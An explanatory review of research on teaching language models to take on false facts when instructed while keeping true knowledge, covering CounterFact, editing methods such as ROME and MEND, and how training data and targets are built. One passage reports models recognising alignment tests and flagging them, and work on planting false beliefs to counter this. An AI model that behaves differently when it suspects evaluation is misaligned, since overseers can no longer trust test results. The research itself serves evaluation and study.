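# Teaching a language model to adopt new false facts on instruction while keeping its true knowledge intact

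## What it means to learn a false fact on instruction

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answers factual questions mostly from what it learned in its original training on a very large body of text. People who run a model often want to change a few of its answers later without affecting the rest. One way is to give the model a document and a plain-language instruction about what to learn from it. Models do not reliably follow such instructions by default, so researchers train them to, mostly using false facts.

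A good example comes from Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026), in *Tell Me What To Learn*. Their documents are short bulleted lists of made-up facts. A small one in their style could read:

- Angola is located in Antarctica
- Lady Gaga plays the violin
- PGM-11 Redstone, developed by Nissan

The document comes with a *learning instruction* to memorise only the facts about continents and ignore everything else. The model should then answer "Antarctica" when asked which continent Angola is in. It should still answer that Lady Gaga plays the piano and that Chrysler built the Redstone missile, because the instruction did not cover musicians or companies. It should also still place Kenya in Africa. The document does not mention Kenya, but a clumsy change to the model's knowledge of Angola can easily alter its answers about other African countries. If the same document came with an instruction to learn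 only the facts about musicians, the model should answer that Angola is in Africa and that Lady Gaga plays the violin.

"Africa" is the *true answer* to the question about Angola, and "Antarctica" is the *false answer* that the document supplies. Under the continents instruction, Angola's continent is the *targeted fact*, while Lady Gaga's instrument and the missile's maker are *ignored facts*. Kenya's continent is a *neighbour fact*, a fact about another subject that has the same true answer as the targeted fact.

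### Why the facts are false

Suppose the document had instead given Luanda as the capital of Angola, and the model answered "Luanda" when asked for the capital. This answer would not show whether the model had learned anything, since almost any language model could have given it without the document. The answer "Antarctica" is much stronger evidence of learning, which is the reason Bennett and colleagues give for using false facts.

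The facts come from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) compiled in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test methods for changing single facts inside a model. Earlier tests often asked for a new answer that the model already rated as likely, which made the task look easier than it was. Meng and colleagues therefore chose false answers that initially had low scores compared with the true ones.

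Even before any editing, GPT-2 XL, a small model by today's standards, assigned a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one in 22% of cases, and the somewhat larger GPT-J did so in 16%. Presumably these models had never learned many of the facts well. So a false answer is good evidence of learning only if the tester has checked how often the model gave it before editing, and testing whether a model keeps the true answer is meaningful only where the model already had it.

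False facts make a better test than real events from after the model's training ended. Both are new to the model, but it has no old answers about the real events for the new training to protect, and protecting old answers is most of the difficulty. With the false statement about Angola, a tester can easily tell whether the model learned it, because the model answers "Antarctica" if it did and "Africa" if it did not.

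Using false facts makes the test somewhat artificial, since nobody wants a working assistant to say that Angola is in Antarctica. Bennett and colleagues built it because they knew of no real-world test that checks both what a model learned and what it ignored. Their experiments use bulleted lists of false facts and don't test whether the results carry over to an actual organisation's documents.

### What the ability would be good for

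One use is learning from documents that mix useful and outdated content. Bennett and colleagues describe a medical practice that wants an AI system to support patients after surgery. The practice has years of transcripts of calls between nurses and patients. These are a good record of when nurses passed worrying cases to a doctor, which the doctors would like the model to learn, but the medical protocols mentioned in the calls are out of date. The practice's internal protocol documents contain current procedures and billing rules, but their tone is far too technical for patients. A system that learns everything it reads would pick up the old protocols and the technical tone too. Customer service raises a similar problem. In all these cases, people want the model to learn true facts, and experiments use false facts as stand-ins for them.

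The other use, alignment evaluation, depends on the fact being false. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for instance whether it deceives people when that would help it reach a goal. A model that recognises the test could behave well for as long as the test lasts. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. They scored each model by how well it ranked the tests above the real conversations, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families the newest model always scored highest. Because the researchers asked for this judgment, the scores don't measure how often models bring up being tested without a prompt. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where this happened.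 An outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because its output stated so often that it was in a test that the results were unreliable.

The obvious remedy is to tell the model that it is in real use. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) tested this by putting the claim in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation. This helped somewhat, but the models still indicated that they were being evaluated 15% to 55% of the time.

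Telling a model that something is true is evidently not enough to make the model act as if it is. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, want a model that treats a supplied statement the way it treats the fact that Angola is in Africa. An existing technique, synthetic document finetuning, does this by training the model on generated documents that assume the new fact, but each new set of facts needs its own round of training. Sutradhar and Roger instead try to train one model that will hold any fact placed in a specially marked part of its prompt. The marks themselves serve as the instruction to learn the fact, so the prompt has no sentence explaining what to learn and what to ignore.

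### Weights, context and fine-tuning

A language model breaks text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this with its *weights*, a large set of numbers (about eight billion in Qwen3-8B, the model that Sutradhar and Roger mainly used). The original training has the model repeatedly guess the next token in ordinary text and adjusts the weights after each batch of guesses. The model learns facts as a by-product. For example, "Africa" becomes a likely continuation of "Angola is located in" because it was a good guess in the training text. Meng and colleagues found evidence that weights in a model's middle layers do much of this recall, and they could make a model place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris by editing a single layer.

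The *context window* is the text a model can take in at once, including the system prompt, the conversation so far and any pasted documents. Text in the window affects the model's answers only while it stays there, and it doesn't change the weights. Bennett and colleagues use something between the context window and the weights, a *neural memory*, which is a set of stored lists of numbers that a document updates and the model uses in later answers.

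*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Each example here pairs an input with a *target answer*, the answer the model should give. The same question can have different targets, depending on the document and instruction the model has received. For "Which continent is Angola in?" the target is "Antarctica" if the document came with the continents instruction, and "Africa" if it came with the musicians instruction or if the model received no document.

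Training needs a number for how far the model is from the target, and the usual choice is the *cross-entropy loss*. Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) define it, for next-word prediction, as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct word:

loss = −ln(probability of the target)

A model might start out giving "Africa" a probability of 0.9 and "Antarctica" a probability of 0.01. With the continents instruction, the target is "Antarctica", so the loss is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss, which falls to 0.69 when "Antarctica" reaches a probability of 0.5 and to 0.11 when it reaches 0.9. The probabilities are invented, but the logarithms come from Thomas (2025), *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20*.

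With the musicians instruction, the target is "Africa", which already has a probability of 0.9, so the loss starts at 0.11 and there is little to correct. But both examples use the same weights, so training the model to answer "Antarctica" in one can also make "Africa" less likely in the other. If the probability of "Africa" falls to 0.1 under the musicians instruction, the loss there rises to 2.3 and training raises the probability again. The document and question are identical in both examples, so the model can get both losses low only by making its answer depend on the instruction. Without the musicians example and others like it, nothing in training would keep the model from answering "Antarctica" in every situation. This failure, called the *blanket false answer*, is the main danger in this kind of training.

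### Learning a fact and repeating a text

A model with the Angola document in its context window can produce "Antarctica" by copying it. Whether this counts as learning depends on what the fact will be used for, and researchers do not all use the same standard.

One way to check whether a model has learned a fact is to ask about it after removing the document that stated it. Bennett and colleagues' system stores the document in its neural memory, then answers questions without the text in front of it. Another check is to reword the question. Meng and colleagues designed CounterFact to distinguish lasting storage of a fact from what they call "superficial regurgitation" of the words, and each record includes rephrased versions of its prompt. In one trial, they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, with a limit on how far the weights could move. The model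 then placed Curie in medicine or physics depending on the phrasing, so it had learned little more than a response to certain words.

Sutradhar and Roger keep the false fact in the model's prompt the whole time, so they can't test the model by removing the text. Instead, they look at how the model uses the fact. A second model judges each response, which passes only if it acts on the fact and never mentions the prompt as the source, even in the reasoning before the answer. They call the share of responses that pass the *belief rate*. For the original Qwen3-8B, it was 0.09 on simple questions. The model went along with some of the false facts, but it almost always mentioned where they had come from when it did.

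They also ask about more distant consequences of the fact. One false fact is that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and one of the questions is roughly how many metres above sea level Canada's capital sits. For the false fact that Angola is in Antarctica, a comparable question would be what to pack for a week in Luanda. A model that had only learned to associate "Angola" with "Antarctica" might well suggest clothes for warm weather.

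Sutradhar and Roger use "belief" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believed the fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) built tests of how deep such a belief goes. They found that synthetic document finetuning often, but not always, produces a belief that passes these tests, and that putting the fact in the prompt does not. Bennett and colleagues use a less demanding test, in which the questions only reword the learned fact. A good result shows that the model gives the new answer after the document is gone, but not whether it would draw any conclusions from the fact.

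### The four requirements

Under either standard, the model has to meet four requirements together:

1. It changes the targeted fact. After the document and the continents instruction, the model puts Angola in Antarctica, however the question is worded.
2. It keeps the ignored facts. Lady Gaga still plays the piano, although the document with the violin in it is the same one that moved Angola.
3. It keeps the neighbour facts. Kenya is still in Africa.
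4. It changes nothing before the instruction arrives. Until then, Angola is in Africa too.

Changing the targeted fact is easier than keeping other facts intact. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on one false fact at a time, and in 100% of cases it then ranked the false answer above the true one. But it ranked the true answer higher on only 10% of the neighbour facts, down from 83% before fine-tuning. In the Curie trial, two of the other editing methods they tried also changed an unrelated fact. When Pierre Curie's field was changed to medicine, Robert Millikan, another physicist, became a medical scientist in the model's output too.

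Ignoring part of a document is hard for a model even when the instruction to do so is in its context window. When Bennett and colleagues put their documents and instructions into the context window of Qwen3-14B, it gave the new answer for 97% of the targeted facts but kept the true answer for under 3% of the ones it was supposed to ignore. In effect, it accepted the whole document. A model that never changed any answer would learn nothing and keep all its true answers, so a score on any one of the requirements is not very informative by itself.

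The requirement about timing matters because the model receives training documents one after another, with questions in between. Bennett and colleagues call such a sequence an *episode*. Early in an episode, Angola's continent may be an *upcoming fact*, one that a later document will instruct the model to change. Over many episodes, the model could learn the pairing of Angola with Antarctica in its weights. It would then pass any test that asks about Angola only after the document has arrived. Asking about Angola earlier in the episode would reveal this, because the model would not yet have received anything that could justify "Antarctica".

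## Choosing where the new fact is kept: context, memory or weights

A false fact, such as that Angola is in Antarctica, can be kept in the context window, a neural memory or the model's weights. The context window is usually the best place for a few facts that may be withdrawn later, because it needs little preparation and deleting the text removes the fact. Neural memory suits a long stream of documents that each come with their own instruction. Changing the weights makes sense for permanent facts, but someone has to select them beforehand because ordinary weight training can't act on an instruction about what to learn.

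All three options can begin with one round of weight training that teaches the model a general skill, such as following a passage on request. They differ in where they store each new fact after that.

### What models do with a contradicting passage

Placing a document in the context window needs no training, but models vary widely in how often they answer from it. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models false statements, such as a wrong capital for a country, and then asked about the same facts. The models gave their memorised answer 24% of the time, averaged over six kinds of fact. The share ranged from 7% for company founders and headquarters to 58% for official languages. Larger models generally gave the memorised answer more often, partly because small models had memorised fewer of the facts. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name any of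 the book authors in the test, even when they were given no false statement.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. In all 31 models, a fluent passage elaborating the false claim made the false answer more likely than a bare sentence did. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, lowered the share of memorised answers by 13 points on average in the Qwen3 models but raised it by 21 points in the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3.

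A practitioner has to measure how a particular model responds to a particular prompt before deciding what the training should correct. The training should include examples of ignoring text in the prompt if the model accepts all of it, or examples of following that text if the model keeps answering from what it learned in earlier training.

### Training a model to follow or ignore its context

Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, found that Google's T5 and PaLM models tended to ignore passages that contradicted them, and that larger models did so more. They responded by fine-tuning the models on false passages. For each question, a model proposed a plausible false answer, and the researchers substituted it for the true one throughout a passage. In one passage, the officials who dissolved the Warsaw Pact meet in Russia, when in fact they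 met in Hungary, and the target answer is "Russia". Other training examples pair a question with a passage that does not answer it, or with no passage. The target there is the answer that the model gave before fine-tuning, when it had only the question:

M′(passage + question) = the passage's answer, if the passage answers the question

M′(passage + question) = M(question), if it does not

Here M is the original model and M′ is the fine-tuned one. M(question), the original model's answer, is often true but sometimes wrong, and the researchers deliberately kept the wrong answers as targets. If the model does not know an answer and the passage does not contain it, training on the true answer would teach the model that answers come from somewhere other than the passage. Conventional fine-tuning includes many such examples, and after it PaLM 62B followed false passages only 15% of the time. Using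 the model's own answers and dropping the dataset with the most mismatched passages raised this to 52%, with no false passages in the training data.

Adding the false passages helped further. PaLM 540B, the largest model, followed false passages 24 times as often as it did after conventional fine-tuning and was six times better at ignoring irrelevant ones.

Training on so many false answers could have taught the models to give them even without the passage. Li and colleagues tested this by asking the training questions again with no passage. The share of false answers rose by at most about one percentage point, from 6.1% to 7.2% in one of the T5 models. In PaLM 540B, it rose from 0.6% to 0.7%. The training examples with no passage probably helped keep the increase small, since they gave the models practice at answering from memory.

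In this method, the model decides whether a passage is relevant, and the user cannot overrule it. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, added an instruction either to ignore the passage or to rely only on it. Every passage and question appears twice in their training data, once with each instruction. If the passage puts Paris in England, the target answer to "Where is Paris?" is "England" when the instruction is to rely on the passage and "France" when it is to ignore it. A pair counted as correct only if the model got both answers right, so a model that always followed the passage would score zero. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 scored 85% to 95%. The skill transferred only partly to other material. Llama's score fell somewhat when the answer took an extra step of reasoning, and a lot on arithmetic problems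 in which the passage changed the value of a number.

Minder and colleagues then found a single direction in the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 16, that largely determined whether the model used the passage or its memory. They removed the instruction and set the position along this direction by hand, which meant changing one number. The fine-tuned model still got 83% of the pairs right, compared with 95% when it had the instruction. The same method worked on 73% of pairs in a version of the model without this fine-tuning. Models apparently have much of the ability already, and fine-tuning mainly connects it to the instruction.

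In these experiments, the instruction applies to the whole passage, so the models never had to accept one line and reject the next, which is the harder task that Bennett and colleagues set.

### Protecting other facts in the context window

A new fact in the context window can also affect answers it should leave alone. To prevent this, *Learning to Edit* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained models on about 60,000 examples. It paired each new fact with some questions whose answers should change and others whose answers should not. For example, if the new fact changes the city where football originated, the sport's governing body should stay the same. The training data also included the same questions without the new fact, so the model could learn from the contrast.

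Training on questions whose answers should not change helped the model keep its unrelated answers. With the full training data, Llama 2 7B gave the new answer in 99.9% of cases and kept 81% of unrelated answers. Without those questions, it gave the new answer just as often but kept only 66% of unrelated answers.

It is also possible to get much of this protection without training. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, put 32 worked examples in the prompt ahead of the new fact. The examples are of three kinds:

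- A *copy* example states a new fact and repeats the question in the same words.
- An *update* example rewords the question. After the statement that Einstein specialised in maths, it asks which subject he studied and answers "maths".
- A *retain* example asks about something else. After the statement that Messi plays tennis, it asks who produced Google and gives the usual answer.

For each new fact, a search program picks the most similar examples from a training set. Zheng and colleagues compared this method on CounterFact with several ways of changing GPT-J's weights. ROME is Meng and colleagues' single-layer editing method, and MEND uses a second network that learns to edit the weights. The first two score columns give the percentage of cases in which the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The last gives the percentage in which it still gave the true answer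 the higher probability for a neighbour fact.

| Method | Place | Targeted fact | Targeted fact, reworded | Neighbour fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | 99.9 | 96.4 | 11.9 |
| MEND | Weights | 90.4 | 53.4 | 57.6 |
| ROME | Weights | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 |
| New fact only | Context | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 |
| New fact and 32 examples | Context | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 |

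The bare statement changed the targeted fact almost every time but damaged most of the neighbour facts. Adding the worked examples repaired nearly all of this damage and brought the prompt's performance close to ROME's. In OPT-175B, a much larger model, the examples raised the neighbour score from 32 to 85. These scores only compare two answers, so they do not guarantee that the model would write the higher-rated one.

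### What context costs

The model has to process the text in its context window for every question. The computation for *attention*, the step that combines information from different tokens, grows with the square of the text's length. Quality can also fall as facts accumulate. In *EVEDIT*'s experiments (2024), keeping new facts in the context window worked best for small numbers of edits but did worse than a fine-tuning method once there were 59.

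One way round this is to keep the facts in a separate store and fetch only the relevant ones. Jiang and colleagues fetched the three stored facts most similar to each question. To prepare the model for imperfect searches, they added one or two similar but unneeded facts to half of the training examples. With 1,000 facts in the store, the model still gave the new answer 99.6% of the time. On questions that required a further inference from the new fact, its score fell from 86% with ten stored facts to 77% with 1,000. The initial training took about nine hours, but adding new facts afterwards required no further training. For ten edits, ROME took roughly 120 times as long as this method to go from receiving the facts to answering.

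The store contains only facts that someone has already chosen to change, so a learning instruction would have to apply earlier, when someone decides what to store.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning cannot ignore part of a document

Fine-tuning a model directly on a document makes the document's text more likely. The loss has a term for every token:

loss = −Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

The Angola document contributes terms for "Antarctica", "violin" and "Nissan" to the sum. If someone puts an instruction at the top to learn only the facts about continents, the instruction becomes part of the text before "violin", but the sum still includes the term for "violin", whether or not the instruction covers musicians. If the model gives "violin" a probability of 0.02, its term is 3.9, and training lowers that term by making "violin" more likely after "Lady Gaga plays the". The same weights later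 answer questions about Lady Gaga without the document, so the change can easily carry over to those answers.

An engineer could delete the line about the violin or leave its tokens out of the loss. This would work, but the engineer would be following the instruction instead of the model. Jiang and colleagues instead computed the loss only on the answers to questions. The model then reads the new fact but never has to predict it, and the right answer can depend on what else is in the prompt.

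Labelling a statement as false has the same problem. If a training document says that the next sentence is untrue and then says that Angola is in Antarctica, the loss still falls as "Antarctica" becomes more likely. A model could learn to produce the word only after such a warning, but the document doesn't train it to do so, because it includes no example in which the warning is absent and the target is "Africa". Finding out how much a label would reduce the learning in practice would require training models on the same false statements with and without the label, then asking about them in a fresh conversation.

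Training a model on contradictions without labeling them can badly damage its other knowledge. For *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025), Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues taught models from the GPT family 2,000 facts and then trained them on 1,000 more. The models largely kept what they had learned before when the later facts concerned invented subjects, but lost much of their unrelated knowledge when the later facts contradicted existing ones. Confining the changes to parts of the network that earlier training had used little helped with facts that contradicted nothing, but did not solve the problem with contradictions. Since false facts are meant to contradict what the model knows, training them into its weights requires an explicit safeguard for the rest of its knowledge.

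### Training an editor to change one fact and hold others still

One safeguard is to train a second network, an *editor*, to change the model's weights. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) introduced *KnowledgeEditor*, in which the editor calculates a shift to add to the weights. The editor is trained on many sample edits to produce the new answer while limiting how far the model's other predictions move.

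MEND, which Mitchell and colleagues (2021) presented in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, starts from the *gradient*, the direction in which ordinary fine-tuning would move the weights, and learns to transform it into a less harmful one. This takes little computation because the gradient for a single input to a layer is the product of two lists of numbers. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, MEND handles about 8,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

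The loss for training such an editor has two terms:

loss = c × [−ln p′(new answer)] + KL(p ‖ p′)

Here p and p′ are the probabilities given by the original and edited models, respectively. The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the changed fact. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, calculated on questions that the edit should not affect. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) gives the weight c in MEND as 0.1.

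As a made-up example, suppose the edited model gives "Antarctica" a probability of 0.01 for Angola. The first term is then 0.1 × 4.6, or 0.46. Suppose also that the original model gives "Africa" a probability of 0.9 for Kenya, and the edit lowers this to 0.5. If we group all other answers together, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Damaging the answer about Kenya therefore adds almost as much to the loss as failing to change the answer about Angola.

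The KL term compares the edited model with the unedited model, not with the truth, so it would preserve a wrong answer about Kenya as firmly as a right one. This fits the usual definition of a successful edit. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, counts an edit as specific if answers to unrelated questions match those of the unedited model.

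The protection depends heavily on which questions go into the KL term. In *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*, Hase, Diab and colleagues (2023) used a loss with up to five terms. Three reward the new answer, the same answer to reworded questions, and correct answers to questions about what follows from the new fact. For instance, a model that learns that vipers are vertebrates should also say that they have brains. The other two are KL terms, one for random facts and one for other facts about the same subject, such as where a person studied when the edit concerns a prize they won.

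On facts from Wikidata, Hase and colleagues' editor changed 88% of the targeted facts and left 48% of the other answers about the same subject unchanged. KnowledgeEditor changed 75% of the targeted facts and left 41% of the other answers unchanged. Plain gradient descent, without an editor, changed 98% and left 41% unchanged. The KL terms evidently helped, but even the best of the three methods altered more than half of the answers it should have left alone. The models had only about 100 million weights, so larger ones may behave differently. KnowledgeEditor also failed almost completely when making several edits in a row. Hase and colleagues recovered much of the lost performance by training their editor on sequences of edits.

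These editors receive a question and its new answer, and do not pick out facts from a document themselves. Before they could apply the continents instruction, a person or another program would have to turn it into a list of edits.

### Making a gradient step imitate a prompt

Models often use a fact in the prompt better than one learned through fine-tuning, so some researchers train the weights to reproduce the effect of a prompt. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) describes fine-tuning a model to give the same answers without a particular prompt as it gave with that prompt. On CounterFact, the fine-tuned model matched the prompted one on reworded questions and did slightly worse on neighbour facts. *In-Context Editing* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes training a model to match the probabilities it produces when the new information is in context, instead of training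 it towards a single correct answer.

Both methods need a training process for each new set of facts. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, prepared a model so that one ordinary gradient step would be enough. This preparation is a form of *meta-training*, or training a model to learn better. It repeats four steps:

1. A frozen copy of the original model reads a document and a question together. The researchers record the probabilities it assigns as it answers.
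2. The model in training receives the document alone and takes one gradient step on it: θ′ = θ − η∇L(document, θ). Here θ stands for the weights, L is the usual loss for predicting text, and η sets the size of the step.
3. The updated model, with weights θ′, answers the question without the document. The KL divergence measures how far its probabilities are from the recorded ones.
4. An outer training step changes the original weights θ so that the gap will be smaller next time. This requires calculating how a change in θ would affect the result of step 2. An extra term in the loss keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text.

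For example, if the document says that Bob works at Best Buy, the updated model should be able to say that he works at an electronics store. After enough rounds, a single gradient step on a new document should have much the same effect as putting the document in the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, using SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. Without meta-training, the model answered 47% correctly after a gradient step on the passage and 88% with the passage in its prompt. Meta-training closed part of this gap, raising the 47% to 59%, and confining the changes to a small set of added weights raised it further to 72%. These figures come from a version that used the correct answers as targets, but imitating the prompted model gave very similar results in the main comparison.

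The benefit of meta-training disappeared when the model had to absorb several passages. A model meta-trained to absorb one passage at a time scored 57% after one passage but 40% after sixteen, slightly worse than the model without meta-training. Meta-training it to absorb sixteen at once raised the sixteen-passage score to 47%. The skill also failed to transfer between kinds of text, as meta-training on Wikipedia articles barely changed the SQuAD score.

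In principle, the document in step 1 could include a learning instruction, and the gradient step could then train the model to imitate one that had obeyed it. Zhang and colleagues did not try this. The trained model would also copy the prompted model's faults, and prompted models are poor at ignoring parts of a document, so it would make sense to first teach the model to follow learning instructions in its context window.

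### InstructReplay and general abilities

Even if a model learns new facts correctly, training them into its weights can harm unrelated abilities. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three models of about four billion weights on 9,600 questions and answers about engineering or recent biomedical research. One of them, SmolLM3-3B, learned many of the biomedical facts, but its score on a test of following instructions fell from 71% to 9%. Across all the models, a typical response on that test shrank from 190 words to 20. The training answers were short, and the models had started to answer everything briefly. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that required no writing, hardly changed.

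InstructReplay prevents most of this by having the model rehearse its own earlier behaviour. Before fine-tuning, the original model answers 9,600 general requests, including mathematics, coding and translation tasks, and the researchers save the answers. Each training step then uses equal numbers of new facts and saved answers:

loss = cross-entropy on the new facts + 0.25 × KL(original ‖ current) on the saved answers

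The KL term has the same form as the one that protects other facts in a trained editor, but here it limits changes to the model's general behaviour. It reduced the average decline on five general tests from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the models still learned about as many new facts as with ordinary fine-tuning.

The results depended heavily on which text was used for the KL term. When Shi and colleagues applied it to the answers about engineering and biomedicine, the score for following instructions still fell by 43 points. It fell by 14 points with text that the original model had generated without any request, and by under 3 with the model's own answers to general requests. They also tried ordinary cross-entropy training on saved answers. Scores on the general tests then fell by an average of 7.5 points with answers that came with the dataset, compared with 3.1 with the model's own answers.

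The method needs fairly little compute, at little more than two hours on one GPU for each biomedical model. But the KL term affects anything outside the saved answers only indirectly. Shi and colleagues measured general abilities but not neighbour facts, and they mostly taught the models new information rather than contradictions of what they already knew. Someone using the method for the fact about Angola would be wise to add questions about Kenya and other African countries to the saved set.

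### Neural memory

A neural memory can take the instruction into account without keeping the document in the context window. Bennett and colleagues write the update as

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, I_t, D_t)

where the update rule U produces the new memory from the old memory, the instruction and the document. Earlier neural memories, such as MemoryLLM, have no input for an instruction. They follow a fixed objective, usually to store whatever helps predict the text, and so have the same difficulty with "ignore this part" as ordinary fine-tuning.

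The memory has a fixed size, so it does not grow as documents accumulate, but it cannot hold an unlimited number of facts. The developer also has to train the update rule before anyone can use it. Bennett and colleagues trained the model's weights along with the update rule, then left both unchanged when new documents arrived.

Fixed weights make a change easier to undo, since emptying the memory should make the model answer again that Angola is in Africa. They do less to protect other facts while the memory is in use, because the model uses it for every answer, including the one about Kenya. The update rule can be trained to store Angola's new continent without disturbing Kenya's only if the training data include questions about facts that should stay the same.

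## Building the training episodes and setting the target answers

Bennett and colleagues build this kind of training data from CounterFact. Setting the target answers is the hard part, because the right answer depends on which documents and instructions the model has already received. The February 2026 version of their paper has the simplest form of the procedure. A later version, for NeurIPS 2026, combines it with instructions to refuse some questions or change the format of the answers.

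### The facts

A CounterFact record consists mainly of an unfinished sentence, a true answer and a false answer. For "Porsche 911, created by", the true answer is "Porsche" and the false answer is "Honda". Each record also has two rewordings of the sentence and ten sentences about neighbour facts. Meng and colleagues compiled 21,919 records covering about 34 kinds of fact, such as a person's native language or the maker of a product. The records share only 749 answers, so other subjects with the same true answer are usually easy to find.

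Many of the rewordings begin with an unrelated sentence. In "It is monotypic within the genus Kenopia. Shree Pundalik, that was from", for example, the model has to say where an old Indian film was made. The extra sentence presumably makes it harder for a model to rely on the exact wording of the prompt. Training on natural questions would mean removing these sentences or writing new rewordings.

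Some records make poor tests because the false answer can also be true. In *counterfact tracing*, a simplified public copy of the dataset, the Austrian player Andreas Ivanschitz has "soccer" as his true sport and "football" as the false one, which are the same sport in most countries. Ennio Antonelli's true title is "cardinal" and his false one is "bishop", but cardinals are usually bishops too. A model that followed its instructions perfectly could still miss the target on such records. It is worth reading a sample of each kind of fact and removing the bad records before training.

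An instruction such as "learn only the facts about countries" requires facts sorted by category. Bennett and colleagues read through the dataset, found four broad groups and divided each into four categories. They then had GPT-4.1 mini assign the facts to these 16 categories. They started with 21,918 facts, one fewer than Meng and colleagues' count, and removed 404 that fitted no category. They kept the smallest category in each group out of training so they could later test the model on instructions about categories it had never been told to learn.

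| Group | Categories used in training | Training facts | Held-out category (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Countries; US cities and states; cities and states elsewhere | 8,165 | Continents (913) |
| Languages | Major Western European; Eastern European and Mediterranean; Asian, Middle Eastern and Pacific | 2,982 | Northern and Central European (410) |
| Occupations | Music and art; sport; politics, entertainment and religion | 3,418 | Science, academia, law and medicine (641) |
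| Organisations | Technology, industrial and gaming companies; TV, entertainment and news; car companies | 2,624 | Religions (439) |

Angola's continent is in a held-out category, so the model never sees that fact in training.

The categories seem to be based on the false answers. For example, "Hilary Putnam works as an actor" is in the category for politics, entertainment and religion, although Putnam was a philosopher. This makes sense because the document contains only the false answer. Sorting mistakes lead to wrong targets. If "Apple A5 was created by Google" ended up among the car companies, training would penalise the model for correctly ignoring it under the car instruction.

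The training set has 17,189 facts, the validation set has 1,896, and the test set has 4,325. The loss on the validation set is used to decide when to stop training. Every validation fact is also in the test set. The model never trains on these shared facts, so the overlap probably makes little difference, but a separate validation set would be cleaner.

### The documents

A program writes the training documents in four steps:

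1. It draws a random number from 3 to 8.
2. It picks that many of the 12 training categories at random, and takes one random fact from each.
3. It writes each fact as a bullet point, joining the unfinished sentence to the false answer.
4. It sets these facts aside so that no later document reuses them, and starts again. It stops when it can no longer fill a document with at least three facts.

No two facts in a document share a category, so an instruction that names one category covers exactly one fact. Each run of the program makes about 2,950 documents, with an average of five facts each, and leaves roughly 2,650 training facts unused. Most of the unused facts presumably come from large categories, such as cities outside the US, which still have facts left when the small categories run out.

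Bennett and colleagues ran the program five times, producing five training sets with different combinations of facts and 14,782 documents in total. All the documents in an episode come from the same set, so no fact appears twice in an episode. If facts could repeat, one document might come with an instruction to learn that Honda created the Porsche 911 and a later one with an instruction to ignore it, making it unclear whether the target should be "Honda" or "Porsche".

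### The instructions

One instruction begins "Please memorize only the facts about sovereign countries or widely recognized nations" and then lists what to exclude, such as cities, languages and companies. GPT-5.1 wrote nine paraphrases of each training instruction to help the trained model generalise to new wordings. The February version reports 180 training instructions, although its 17 types in ten wordings each would make 170.

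The lists of exclusions slightly weaken the test on held-out categories. Several training instructions in the later version mention continents as something to exclude, so a model tested on the continents instruction was already trained on text containing the word, though only among the things to ignore. A stricter test would omit the held-out categories from these lists.

For each document, the program picks an instruction at random from those that fit. The same fact is therefore targeted in some documents and ignored in others, and the model can't tell which from the document alone. If each instruction covers one fact, a fact is targeted in about one in five of the documents that contain it. If every document with a car in it came with the car-company instruction, the model could reach every target by always learning facts about cars, without using the instruction.

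### The questions and their targets

In the February version, the model gets four questions about each document: two about the targeted fact, one about a neighbour fact and one about an ignored fact. It also gets one question about each of two upcoming facts, which are the targeted facts of the next two documents. These early questions keep the model from learning to give the false answer regardless of what it has been told.

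A single rule sets all the targets:

target = the false answer, if the model has already received an instruction to learn the fact

target = the true answer, in every other case

The target for an ignored fact or a neighbour fact is always the true answer. The target for an upcoming fact is the true answer until its document and instruction arrive, then the false answer.

The prompt is "What is the most correct next word in the following phrase?", followed by a request for a one-word answer and the unfinished sentence. It contains neither the document nor the instruction.

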